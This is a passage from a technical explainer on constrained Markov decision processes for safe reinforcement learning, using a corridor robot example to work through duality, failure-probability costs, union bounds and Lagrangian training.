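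The need to randomise comes from the geometry of linear programs. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many positive variables as constraints. Without a budget, the corridor has ten balance equations and so at most ten positive variables, one for each step, which makes the policy deterministic. The budget adds an eleventh constraint and allows an eleventh positive variable, so both actions can have positive probability at one step.

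The same count holds more widely. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with countably many states and M constraints, if any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that in finite models with K constraints on long-run average cost, it is never necessary to randomise in more than K states. The corridor example shows that a single constraint can be enough to make the optimal policy randomised, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optima with multiple constraints.

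The robot can also toss the coin at the entrance, committing there to three fast steps with probability 0.15 and otherwise to two. The expected visits, return and cost are the same. (*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, studies when a randomised policy can be split in this way in models with more general state and action spaces.) The operator should know that about one crossing in seven uses the plan with a failure probability of 0.065, and that the 0.05 applies only to someone who doesn't yet know how the coin fell.

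A budget also makes the best action depend on where the agent started. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP may not have one. Suppose that the robot starts halfway along the corridor with the same budget of 0.05. Its slow steps use less of the budget because there are fewer of them, so its best policy takes the third-last step fast with probability 0.41 instead of 0.15, even though the robot, the floor and the remaining distance are the same at that step. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best probability of staying put also changes with the starting distribution.

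Many engineers would prefer deterministic policies. The post gives accountability and explainability as reasons, since it is hard to defend a self-driving car that chooses actions at random. In the corridor, a deterministic robot loses only 0.13 of reward, but in general the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Deterministic policies are also harder to find, because deciding whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof converts a road map into an MDP in which a deterministic policy meets the constraints only if it traces a tour through every town exactly once. With randomised policies, the linear program answers the question efficiently in most cases.

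### Putting a price on cost

Linear programs become impractical when there are too many states to list, and they need known transition probabilities. Most safe reinforcement learning therefore relies on a second method, which replaces the budget with a price. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − b).

L subtracts λ for each unit by which a policy exceeds the limit b, and adds λ for each unit by which it falls below b. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, since the remaining term λb is the same for every policy. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies.

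If a policy meets the budget, the term −λ(C − b) is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the policy's return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every λ ≥ 0. Minimising D over λ gives the tightest such bound, and the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum is the duality gap. D is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, one for each policy, so it is easy to minimise if one can evaluate it.

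In the corridor, we can solve the penalized problem by hand. Going fast instead of slow adds 0.961 to the expected reward of the step and 0.019 to the probability of a fall. A fall incurs the penalty λ, and the robot also loses W, the best expected reward, net of expected penalties, that it could still have earned on the remaining steps. Going fast is worthwhile when 0.019 (λ + W) < 0.961, or λ + W < 50.58. W shrinks as the robot approaches the far end, so the fast steps come last. With two steps remaining after the present one, W is 3.881 − 0.0396 λ, and the two speeds are equally good at λ ≈ 48.62.

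| λ | Best policy at this price | Expected return | Expected cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Always fast | 17.93 | 0.183 | 12.610 |
| 48 | Three fast steps | 12.70 | 0.065 | 11.957 |
| 48.62 | Two or three fast steps | 11.81 or 12.70 | 0.047 or 0.065 | 11.947 |
| 49 | Two fast steps | 11.81 | 0.047 | 11.948 |
| 60 | Always slow | 9.95 | 0.010 | 12.348 |

The lowest value, 11.947, equals the return of the randomised policy from the linear program, so the gap is zero.

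The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget. Raising the permitted failure probability from 0.050 to 0.051 would raise the best return by about 0.049. By choosing 0.05, the operator has implicitly set the penalty for a fall at 48.6, about the reward for four crossings, and might want to reconsider the budget given that figure.

The penalty λ is much harder to choose than the budget. As λ rises from 41 to 51, the best policy changes from always fast to always slow. A penalty of 40 would produce a robot that falls on 18 percent of crossings, and a penalty of 51 would produce the most cautious robot possible. This is probably part of why Mestres and colleagues found no clear way to set PPO's penalty weight in advance.

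### When the gap is zero

The best return that any policy can achieve within a budget is a concave function of that budget. If one policy is best for a budget of 0.04 and another for 0.06, averaging their occupation measures gives the occupation measure of a third policy, whose return and cost are the averages of the other two. The curve of best return against budget therefore never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. At any budget inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and never falls below it. The slope of that line is the optimal λ, and because the line touches the curve, the bound from duality is tight.

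Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this argument to prove that the gap is zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly. The second condition, known as Slater's condition, keeps the budget away from the edge of the attainable range, where the curve can rise vertically and no finite multiplier would work. In the corridor, the always-slow policy satisfies it with an expected cost of 0.01. A finite linear program doesn't need this condition because its curve consists of finitely many straight pieces. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that the primal and dual linear programs also have no gap for total costs under suitable conditions. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's result for p-safety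 also relies on a linear program.

The argument requires that occupation measures can be averaged. If the operator forbids randomisation, D(λ) stays the same, because some deterministic policy always maximises the Lagrangian. But the best permitted return drops to 11.81, which leaves a duality gap of 0.13. Uncertainty about the model can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the policy must satisfy the constraint in the worst case. This example has a non-zero gap, which disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

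The result of Paternain and colleagues is surprising at first because a CMDP is not a convex problem in the policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't average their outcomes. In the corridor, choosing slow or fast by a fair coin toss before every step gives a failure probability of 0.100, whereas the failure probabilities of the always-slow and always-fast policies average 0.096. The problem is even more irregular as a function of a neural network's weights.

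Networks also can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues therefore call a family of policies ε-universal if, for any policy at all, some member of the family has action probabilities within a total difference of ε in every state. The occupation measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, so small errors at each step don't accumulate without limit. It follows that the optimal dual value over the family lies below the true constrained optimum by at most

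(B_0 + ‖λ‖ B) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_0 bounds the reward per step, B bounds the constrained quantities per step, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. Take γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 2, costs of at most 1 and a multiplier of 50. An ε of 0.001 then allows a shortfall of 5.2, where the highest conceivable return is 200. So the gap vanishes as the family becomes richer, although a high price on cost and a long effective horizon both slow this down.

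The networks in use may not be rich enough. Paternain and colleagues concede that most of them output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate arbitrary distributions. For example, if the best policy swerves left or right around an obstacle with equal probability, a single bell-shaped distribution centred between the two can't represent it.

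### What zero gap does not promise

A zero duality gap means that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, but it doesn't provide a way to reach either. Evaluating D(λ) requires finding the global optimum of a reinforcement learning problem, and gradient ascent on a network's weights can stop at a local one. Paternain and colleagues therefore assume that, for every λ, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within some fixed δ of the maximum (here δ is an optimisation error, unrelated to failure). The assumption is reasonable where reinforcement learning is known to work well, but nobody can verify it for a particular robot. If the algorithm gets stuck at a poor policy, the measured value of the Lagrangian may not be an upper bound on the constrained optimum.

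Their experiment illustrates this with an agent on a grid that must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with probability 99 percent. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the Lagrangian problem exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the gap effectively disappeared. With a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Grouping grid cells, which restricts the policies the agent can represent, widened the gap, and agents with the coarsest grouping couldn't learn to reach the goal.

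Even with perfect optimisation, a further problem would remain. The operator needs a policy, but the convergence theorem only bounds a number, the dual value.

### The right price and the wrong policy

Even if the corridor's designer knows the exact optimal multiplier and sets the reward to r − λc, a perfect algorithm may return a policy that breaks the budget. Under this reward, two and three fast steps are equally good, and so is every mixture of them. The algorithm may return the policy with two fast steps, which meets the budget, or the one with three, which exceeds it by falling on 6.5 percent of crossings. The reward gives no advantage to the mixture with probability 0.15. The exact tie is at λ = 48.6236, so if the designer rounds the multiplier to 48.6, three fast steps become strictly better and a perfect algorithm will always break the budget.

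When only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, some policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ do not solve it. The constrained optimum is always a maximiser, but fixing λ gives an ordinary MDP, which also has a deterministic maximiser. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal-probability strategy is safe if the opponent starts to adapt. Similarly, the policy we want is a maximiser whose Lagrangian value would stay the same if λ were chosen again to minimise it.

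*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the optimal Lagrange multipliers don't distinguish good policies from bad ones. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. The optimal multipliers make a visit to either site worth the same as a visit to the base, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian. If one site's multiplier is above the optimal value and above the other site's multiplier, the agent stays at that site forever. If both multipliers are below the optimal value, the agent spends half its time at the base and fails to meet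 at least one requirement.

So no fixed reward can make the randomised optimum the only optimal policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) makes this point for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs, and instead treats these problems as a game between the policy and an adversary that sets the costs.

A policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers solves the constrained problem if it also satisfies every constraint and meets with equality each one that has a positive multiplier, because the Lagrangian then equals the policy's return. In the corridor, the designer could measure the fall probabilities of both deterministic policies and calculate the weight to put on the riskier one: (0.05 − 0.0473) / (0.0654 − 0.0473), or about 0.15. Both measurements must be accurate, and the multiplier doesn't supply them.

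Algorithms that learn λ during training run into the same difficulty. In the three-location example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the policy kept switching between always staying at a site and always leaving it. The agent spent the required third of its time there on average over the run, but none of the individual policies met the requirement. Stopping such a run at an arbitrary update therefore gives no assurance about the policy it leaves behind. (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to reduce oscillations in a related setting, where a network learns a separate multiplier for each state.)

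One remedy is to keep all the policies from the run and pick one at random for each deployment. This gives the right average cost, but storing thousands of networks is impractical, and averaging their weights does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose giving the multiplier to the policy as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier after training. The multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements and switches the agent's behaviour accordingly. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1, and the average reward is close to optimal if the multiplier changes in small steps.

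That guarantee suits a monitoring agent, which can make up for lost time at one site by visiting it later. The corridor robot would alternate between crossings with two and three fast steps and fall on 5 percent of them in the long run. An operator who needs each crossing to have a failure probability of at most 0.05 should use two fast steps every time and accept the return of 11.81.

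## When a limit on expected cost limits the probability of failure

Suppose that every step in the unsafe set has a cost of 1. One policy spends exactly one step in the unsafe set in every episode. Another stays safe in 95 percent of episodes and spends 20 steps there in the remaining 5 percent. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the first has a safety probability of 0 and the second has a safety probability of 0.95.

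The expected number of unsafe steps therefore doesn't determine the failure probability. A CMDP can still limit that probability in two ways. The designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step and no cost to later ones, which makes the expected cost equal to the failure probability. Or the designer can assign a cost to every unsafe step and set the limit on expected cost so low that even the highest failure probability it allows is acceptable.

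### The failure flag and the first-entry cost

To charge only the first unsafe step, the model has to record whether one has already happened. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, add a binary variable to the state for this purpose. Call it the flag B_t. It is 1 while the agent has never been in the unsafe set and 0 ever after:

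B_0 = 1_A(S_0) and B_{t+1} = B_t · 1_A(S_{t+1}).

At the horizon, B_T is the product of all the safe-set indicators, so its expected value is the safety probability.

The first-entry cost of a step is B_t − B_{t+1}. It is 1 on the step that takes the agent into the unsafe set for the first time, and 0 on every other step. Added up over an episode that starts in the safe set, these differences leave 1 − B_T, so

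expected total first-entry cost = 1 − E[B_T] = failure probability.

If the agent starts in the unsafe set, it incurs a cost of 1 immediately. Limiting the expected first-entry cost to δ is equivalent to requiring (1 − δ)-safety. This limit is an ordinary CMDP constraint on the enlarged state, so the linear program and duality theory of the previous section apply. The enlarged model has at most twice as many states as the original. In the opening example, the expected first-entry costs are 1 and 0.05, and the right policy satisfies a limit of 0.05.

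The flag is redundant if the agent can never leave the unsafe set. The corridor is such a case, which is why a cost of 1 per fall already gave the exact failure probability there. Schmid and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that checking the last state is then enough, since an agent that is safe at the end has been safe throughout. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same flag for staying safe. For reach-avoid tasks, it uses a variable with one more value, because the model also has to record whether the agent has reached the target.

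Wisniewski and Bujorianu's p-safety has the same structure. Their process stops on entering the forbidden set, so it needs no flag either, and their safety function F is the expected first-entry cost. Their theorem that p-safe optimisation has no duality gap is therefore a result about a CMDP with this cost. However, the proof needs a restriction, because they give every starting state its own multiplier and at one point move these multipliers through the occupation operator G, which is valid only if all the multipliers are equal. This step is valid when there is a single starting state, since one multiplier is then enough.

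Schmid and colleagues (2023) prove strong duality for finite horizons and continuous states, and use it to build an algorithm. For a given multiplier λ, dynamic programming on the enlarged state finds the policy with the lowest expected cost when an episode that ends with the flag at 1 earns a bonus of λ. A higher λ gives a safer policy, so the algorithm searches by bisection for the smallest λ whose policy meets the safety requirement. An optimal policy picks one of two deterministic policies at random at the start. In the corridor, the search would converge to λ = 48.62, and the two policies would be those with two and three fast steps.

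### A policy that cannot see the flag

The flag matters when the agent can leave the unsafe set. Suppose the corridor robot never falls but can stray into a lane reserved for people, with probability 0.001 on a slow step and 0.02 on a fast one. If it strays, it steers back before its next decision and keeps its reward of 1 or 2. The operator allows at most a 0.05 probability of straying at all during the ten steps. The robot's position does not show whether it has strayed before, so the best policy depends on what else the robot can remember.

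| What the policy can use | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps completed | Fast with probability 0.22 at every step | 12.17 |
| The same, and one coin toss at the entrance | Always fast on 23 percent of crossings, otherwise always slow | 12.32 |
| Number of steps completed and the flag | Fast for two steps and sometimes a third, then slow; always fast after a stray | 12.51 |

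Without the flag or the remembered coin, the problem also has a duality gap. For any penalty on straying, only the always-slow or the always-fast robot maximizes the Lagrangian. The best bound from duality is 12.32, the value of a mixture of those two, whereas the best policy without memory achieves 12.17. Averaging occupation measures, which closed the gap in the previous section, fails here because the cost depends on the flag. The average of two occupation measures is still the occupation measure of some policy, but that policy may have to depend on the flag.

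When the flag is visible, the gap is zero, but the best policy is unattractive. The robot goes fast at the beginning, whereas the robot that could fall saved its fast steps for the end. Strays after the first add no cost, so the robot gains by taking its risk early. If it strays on the first step, it takes the other nine steps fast and strays another 0.18 times on average, compared with 0.028 if it had kept to its original plan.

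Schmid and colleagues noticed this behaviour in 2023 and called it "controversial" for many applications. When all the safe actions have high costs, the optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate the constraint. In 2026 they proposed counting only the costs of safe trajectories. Their new problem includes the accumulated cost in the state and ends with an artificial decision about whether to count the trajectory. The optimal decision never counts an unsafe trajectory, so an agent can't reduce its measured cost by failing at low cost. In their one-step example, the policy that always tries the action with a chance of success now does as well as the one that deliberately fails half the time. For the delivery robot, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7 in 1,000 simulated runs. The method requires more computation, because the accumulated cost is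 another continuous variable that dynamic programming has to discretise.

This removes the reward for failing, but it gives the agent no reason to be careful after a failure. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe trajectories may accumulate more cost, since their costs no longer count. That is harmless if the failure is a crash that ends the run, but it is a poor specification for the robot in the people's lane, where a second stray can injure a second person. A cumulative cost is better in such cases because it counts every stray. It also suits a building that gets too warm, since a week at 26 °C is a bigger nuisance than an hour.

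A designer who cares about both whether anything goes wrong and how much goes wrong can set two budgets in the same CMDP, one on the first-entry cost and one on the total cost.

### Counting every unsafe step

Cumulative costs can also guarantee a failure probability if the budget is strict enough. Let N be the number of times from 0 to T at which the agent is in the unsafe set. The agent fails when N is at least 1. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. So

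P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σ_t P(S_t is unsafe) = E[N].

A policy is therefore (1 − δ)-safe if its expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* proves the equivalent statement that a policy is (1 − δ)-safe if its probability of being safe, averaged over all T + 1 steps, is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). For the corridor, this average has to be at least 0.9955 rather than 0.95.

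A limit on expected cost suits reinforcement learning because the cost of each step depends only on the current state, without a flag. Standard algorithms can estimate the expected cost from trajectories without knowing the dynamics.

How much the bound gives away follows from an exact identity:

E[N] = P(failure) × (average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that fail).

The union bound overstates the failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a run that fails. It is exact when every failure lasts a single step, and 20 times too high for the policy that spends 20 steps in the unsafe set when it fails. For the robot that strays and steers back, it is nearly exact, because two strays in one crossing are rare. A limit of 0.05 expected strays allows about 2.1 fast steps and a return of 12.11, compared with 12.17 for the best policy without memory.

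The result is very different if falls are permanent, because a robot that falls early stays in the unsafe set and adds to the count at every remaining step.

| Policy | Probability of a fall | Expected fallen steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| One fast step at the end | 0.029 | 0.074 |
| Two fast steps at the end | 0.047 | 0.111 |
| Always fast | 0.183 | 1.037 |

The tightened problem, which limits the expected number of fallen steps to 0.05, is infeasible. Even the always-slow robot exceeds this limit, although its safety probability is 0.990, because each of its falls adds 5.5 fallen steps on average. The true constraint would allow two fast steps. An operator who saw only the tightened problem might conclude that the robot can't cross this floor safely.

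The theorem in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* rules this situation out by assuming that some policy is (1 − δ/(T + 1))-safe. Here that means a safety probability of at least 0.9955, and no policy in the corridor is that safe. The condition becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, some policy would have to be safe with a probability of at least about 0.99995.

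A looser requirement makes the problem feasible, but limiting expected fallen steps still lowers the return. If the operator accepts a failure probability of 0.10, the best return is 14.33 under a limit on the failure probability itself and 11.54 under a limit of 0.10 expected fallen steps. For falls, the sensible remedy is to use the first-entry cost again, which counts the fall once and ignores the time spent on the floor.

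Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a family of constraints between the two extremes. The constraints apply to windows of w + 1 consecutive steps, of which there are T + 1 − w, and a window is safe only if the agent is safe throughout it. If the expected number of unsafe windows is at most δ, the union bound again gives (1 − δ)-safety. With w = 0, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps, and with w = T, the only window is the whole trajectory, so the constraint is the exact one.

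In the corridor, with δ again at 0.05, the always-slow policy becomes acceptable at w = 4, and a policy with one fast step at the end becomes acceptable at w = 8. Two fast steps are acceptable only at w = 10, which gives the exact constraint. Intermediate windows therefore recover little of the lost return when failures are permanent. Chen and Paternain use them because the learning signal becomes more random as the window grows, so a medium window may train better than either extreme.

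### Discounting as a random horizon

Most algorithms discount costs, which changes what a budget guarantees. With 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends after each step, whatever the agent does, the episode is still running at time t with probability γ^t, and the expected undiscounted cost up to the random end equals the discounted cost over an infinite horizon. (*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* gives this argument but writes γ^t(1 − γ), which is the probability of ending exactly at time t. The slip changes only a constant factor.)

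If γ is read as the probability that the episode continues after each step, the expected discounted first-entry cost equals the probability of failing before the episode's random end. This is because an entry at time t counts γ^t, the probability that the episode lasts that long. If γ = 0.99, the episode lasts 100 steps on average.

A corridor with exactly ten steps doesn't end at random, so discounting undercounts late falls. With γ = 0.95, the robot that takes its last three steps fast has a discounted first-entry cost of 0.043, which is within a budget of 0.05, although the robot falls on 6.5 percent of crossings. An entry by time T adds at least γ^T to the discounted cost, so a discounted budget of δγ^T is sufficient to restore the guarantee. Here that budget is 0.0299, which narrowly excludes even the robot with two fast steps, whose discounted cost is 0.0305. The designer can avoid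 this exclusion by leaving the safety cost undiscounted.

The union bound has a discounted version for tasks without a fixed end. If

Σ_t γ^t P(S_t is unsafe) ≤ γ^{T₀} δ,

where the sum runs over all future times, then the policy stays safe up to time T₀ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof keeps only the terms up to T₀. Each of them has a weight of at least γ^{T₀}, so γ^{T₀} times the sum of the undiscounted probabilities is at most γ^{T₀}δ. Dividing by γ^{T₀} and applying the union bound gives the result.

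The designer can choose any T₀, but the limit shrinks exponentially as T₀ grows. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.045 for 10 steps, 0.018 for 100 steps and about 0.000002 for 1,000 steps. The constraint also restricts what happens after T₀, but guarantees nothing about it. For example, a slow robot that patrols a corridor indefinitely and stays down once it falls has a discounted count of 9.0. This is 200 times the limit for a ten-step guarantee, although the robot is safe for ten steps with probability 0.990.

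The theorem's condition for a solution to exist is stricter still. In the ten-step case, some policy must remain safe forever with a probability of about 0.9995. Systems with persistent Gaussian noise usually have no such policy. A policy might still meet the budget in these systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Mestres and colleagues study a fixed horizon with a discounted cost, which is probably the most common case in practice. They assign a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this constraint is equivalent to E[N] ≤ δ. With discounting, they prove only that the failure probability is at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ^{−k} for k from 0 to T.

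For the ten-step corridor and γ = 0.99, κ is 1.05 and the bound rises only from 0.050 to 0.053, but the increase becomes a problem over long horizons. In the humanoid experiments of Mestres and colleagues, the policy makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 in total. With γ = 0.99, κ would be about 30, and a δ of 0.05 would give a bound of 1.5, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ makes the guarantee exact again, but it also makes the constraint 30 times stricter. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless discounted because it worked better in training. They also replaced the constant cost for safe states with one that rises smoothly to zero at the boundary of the safe set. This change can only increase the cost, so the guarantee still holds, and the agent gets a signal before it leaves the set.

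### A bound on the lost reward

Since the union-bound constraint is stricter than it needs to be, the designer would like to know how much reward it sacrifices. Chen and colleagues prove a bound. Let P* be the best return under the true constraint on the failure probability and P̂ the best return when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. Then

P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λ δT/(T + 1),

where λ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem, written as a constraint on the average fraction of time spent in the safe set.

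The left inequality holds because, by the union bound, every policy that the tightened problem allows is (1 − δ)-safe. To prove the right inequality, Chen and colleagues introduce a third problem, which requires only that the average fraction of safe time be at least 1 − δ. Every (1 − δ)-safe policy meets this requirement, so the third problem's best return is at least P*. The averages required by the third and tightened problems differ by δ − δ/(T + 1) = δT/(T + 1). Because the best return is a concave function of the budget, relaxing the tightened constraint by this amount raises the best return by at most λδT/(T + 1).

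The argument assumes that the tightened problem has a solution and a finite multiplier, and that the family of policies can represent any rule for choosing actions from the current state. Neural networks can at best approximate every such rule, which adds an error to the right-hand side.

In the corridor with δ = 0.05, the bound gives no limit on the loss because the tightened problem is infeasible. With δ = 0.10, the multiplier is about 270, so the loss is at most 24.6. This is correct but useless, because the true loss is 14.33 − 11.54 = 2.79 and no policy in the corridor earns more than 17.93 in total. A small part of the slack arises because the looser problem permits an average of 1.1 fallen steps, which allows the robot to go fast all the time. Most of it arises because the bound adds λ for every extra fallen step, although the reward stops increasing once the robot always goes fast.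 The bound therefore allows for a return of 36.1, about twice the most that any policy can earn.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two formulations become equivalent as δ approaches zero, but note that λ itself depends on δ. This dependence is decisive in the corridor, where λ roughly doubles and the bound rises from 24.6 to 30.3 as δ falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Just below δ = 0.055, there is no solution. A long horizon also raises the bound more than the factor T/(T + 1) suggests, because λ is the penalty on a fraction of the whole episode. The penalty per unsafe step is λ/(T + 1), and the bound is δT times that penalty.

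Chen and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated agent that moves through a square area with five obstacles. They trained policies with a fixed bonus either for every safe step or for a completely safe episode, varied the size of the bonus, and measured each policy's safety over 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the bonus for whole episodes generally gave a higher return, and the returns stayed below the theoretical bound. The bound could be conservative, but it tightened as the policies became safer. The policy in this experiment was a weighted combination of 441 bell-shaped functions. In a second task, with one large obstacle and a much simpler policy, the bound did not tighten noticeably. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simpler policy, which needed a larger multiplier to reach a given level of safety. The multiplier measures how hard the constraint is to satisfy,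 so the bound is most informative when the constraint is easy to satisfy.

Chen and colleagues show as a corollary that the same quantity limits the duality gap of the problem with the true probability constraint, so the best dual bound exceeds P* by at most λδT/(T + 1). The gap can be positive here, although Schmid and colleagues and Wisniewski and Bujorianu found it to be zero, because Chen and colleagues' policies choose actions from the current state alone. In the example above, where the robot can stray and return, the gap is 0.15. If the state includes the flag, or if failure is permanent, the gap is zero for a sufficiently rich family of policies and the corollary's bound is loose. The flag adds only one bit to the input of a neural network, so a designer who relies on duality should normally include it. Training on the exact constraint also requires the gradient of the safety probability,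 which raises separate difficulties.

### Averaging over starting states

Every expected cost in this section, including the first-entry cost, is also an average over starting states, so a policy can meet even an exact budget and still fail too often from some of them. Suppose a robot uses two entrances equally often and crosses safely with probability 0.90 from the left and 1.00 from the right. It meets the requirement of 0.95 on average, but it fails from the left at twice the permitted rate.

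The same average would even allow 5 percent of all starts to fail with certainty. Maximising the return can push a policy towards such an uneven distribution, because a single multiplier penalises failure equally from every start and risk is therefore concentrated where it adds the most reward. In Chen and colleagues' navigation task, each evaluation episode began at a random point in the safe set, so the safety they measured was an average over starts. A start in a narrow gap between two obstacles could be considerably less safe than this average.

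Wisniewski and Bujorianu avoid the problem by defining the safety function of a set of starting states as its maximum over that set. The equivalent in a CMDP is to give each start its own budget and multiplier. With n equally likely starts, one can also keep the single average and reduce its budget to δ/n, since no start can then have a failure probability above δ. For the two entrances, the average could be at most 0.025. Dividing the budget by n is stricter than necessary for the same reason as the union bound, and it fails for a continuous range of starting positions, where n is infinite.

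If there are only a few possible starting states, it is better to record the starting state as part of the current state. The problem then splits into a separate CMDP for each entrance, and the robot can use its full allowance of 0.05 from either one.

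## Training with Lagrange multipliers and trust regions

After choosing a cost and a budget, a designer needs an algorithm that finds a good policy within that budget. When the transition probabilities are unknown and the policy is a neural network, the most common approach is to alternate between updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ. Researchers call these algorithms primal-dual because they work on the original (primal) problem and its dual together.

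### One cycle of training

The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm averages the total reward and total cost of these episodes to get estimates Ĵ and Ĉ, and also estimates how each would respond to small changes in the policy's weights θ. It then makes two updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ ∇(Ĵ − λ Ĉ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (Ĉ − b)).

The first update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on reward minus λ times cost. The second raises λ if the measured cost exceeded the budget b and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. The step sizes η_θ and η_λ determine how fast θ and λ change.

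For example, suppose the corridor robot starts with λ = 0 and η_λ = 100, and that each policy step finds the best policy for the current λ. The budget is a failure probability of 0.05.

| Cycle | λ | Policy | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 13.3, 26.6, 39.9 | Always fast | 0.183 |
| 5 | 53.2 | Always slow | 0.010 |
| 6 and 7 | 49.2, 48.9 | Two fast steps | 0.047 |
| 8 | 48.6 | Three fast steps | 0.065 |
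| 9 | 50.2 | One fast step | 0.029 |
| 10 | 48.0 | Three fast steps | 0.065 |

The robot far exceeds the budget for four cycles while λ builds up. Then λ overshoots, and the robot becomes as cautious as possible. After that it keeps switching between one, two and three fast steps, because no deterministic policy has a cost of exactly 0.05. If each cycle uses 100 crossings, the robot falls about 100 times in the first ten cycles, twice as often as the budget allows.

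A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but lengthens the delay. With η_λ = 10, the robot would go fast at every step for the first 31 cycles. Sampling noise also affects λ. When the true failure rate is 0.047, the rate measured over 100 crossings has a standard deviation of about 0.02. With η_λ = 100, this moves λ by about 2, which is enough to change the number of fast steps by two.

In practice, the policy moves toward the best response by only one or a few gradient steps at a time, so it lags behind λ just as λ lags behind the cost. Convergence proofs usually deal with this by making λ change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is always nearly optimal for the current λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out a drawback: training may go through many policies that break the constraint before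 the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the cost oscillates

The update for λ adds up past violations, so λ is highest when the cost returns to the budget, and the policy continues to become more cautious. λ then falls gradually while the cost is below the budget, until it is low enough that the policy starts to take risks again. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the Lagrangian method as acting after a violation and says it may oscillate and overshoot.

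Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel use an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988 to make this precise. Write x for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the negative of the return, and g(x) for the excess cost C − b. If x and λ both change continuously, with λ changing at rate α g(x), the two updates combine into

ẍ + A ẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ ∇²g.

This is the equation of a damped oscillator. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the budget like a spring, and A determines how quickly the oscillations die out. If A is positive definite, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, but it may overshoot the budget several times first. The equation treats the constraint as an equality, but standard techniques extend the result to inequalities.

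### PID control of the multiplier

In control engineering, a controller that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the present error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the measurement is changing. Stooke and colleagues apply this combination, known as PID control, to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P (Ĉ − b) + K_I I + K_D max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_previous)).

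I is the running total of Ĉ − b, also kept at or above zero, and the three K's are weights the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the traditional update. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so it never slows a decrease.

An invented run of six updates with a budget of 0.05 shows how the timing differs. The cost before the first update was also 0.02.

| Update | Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative |
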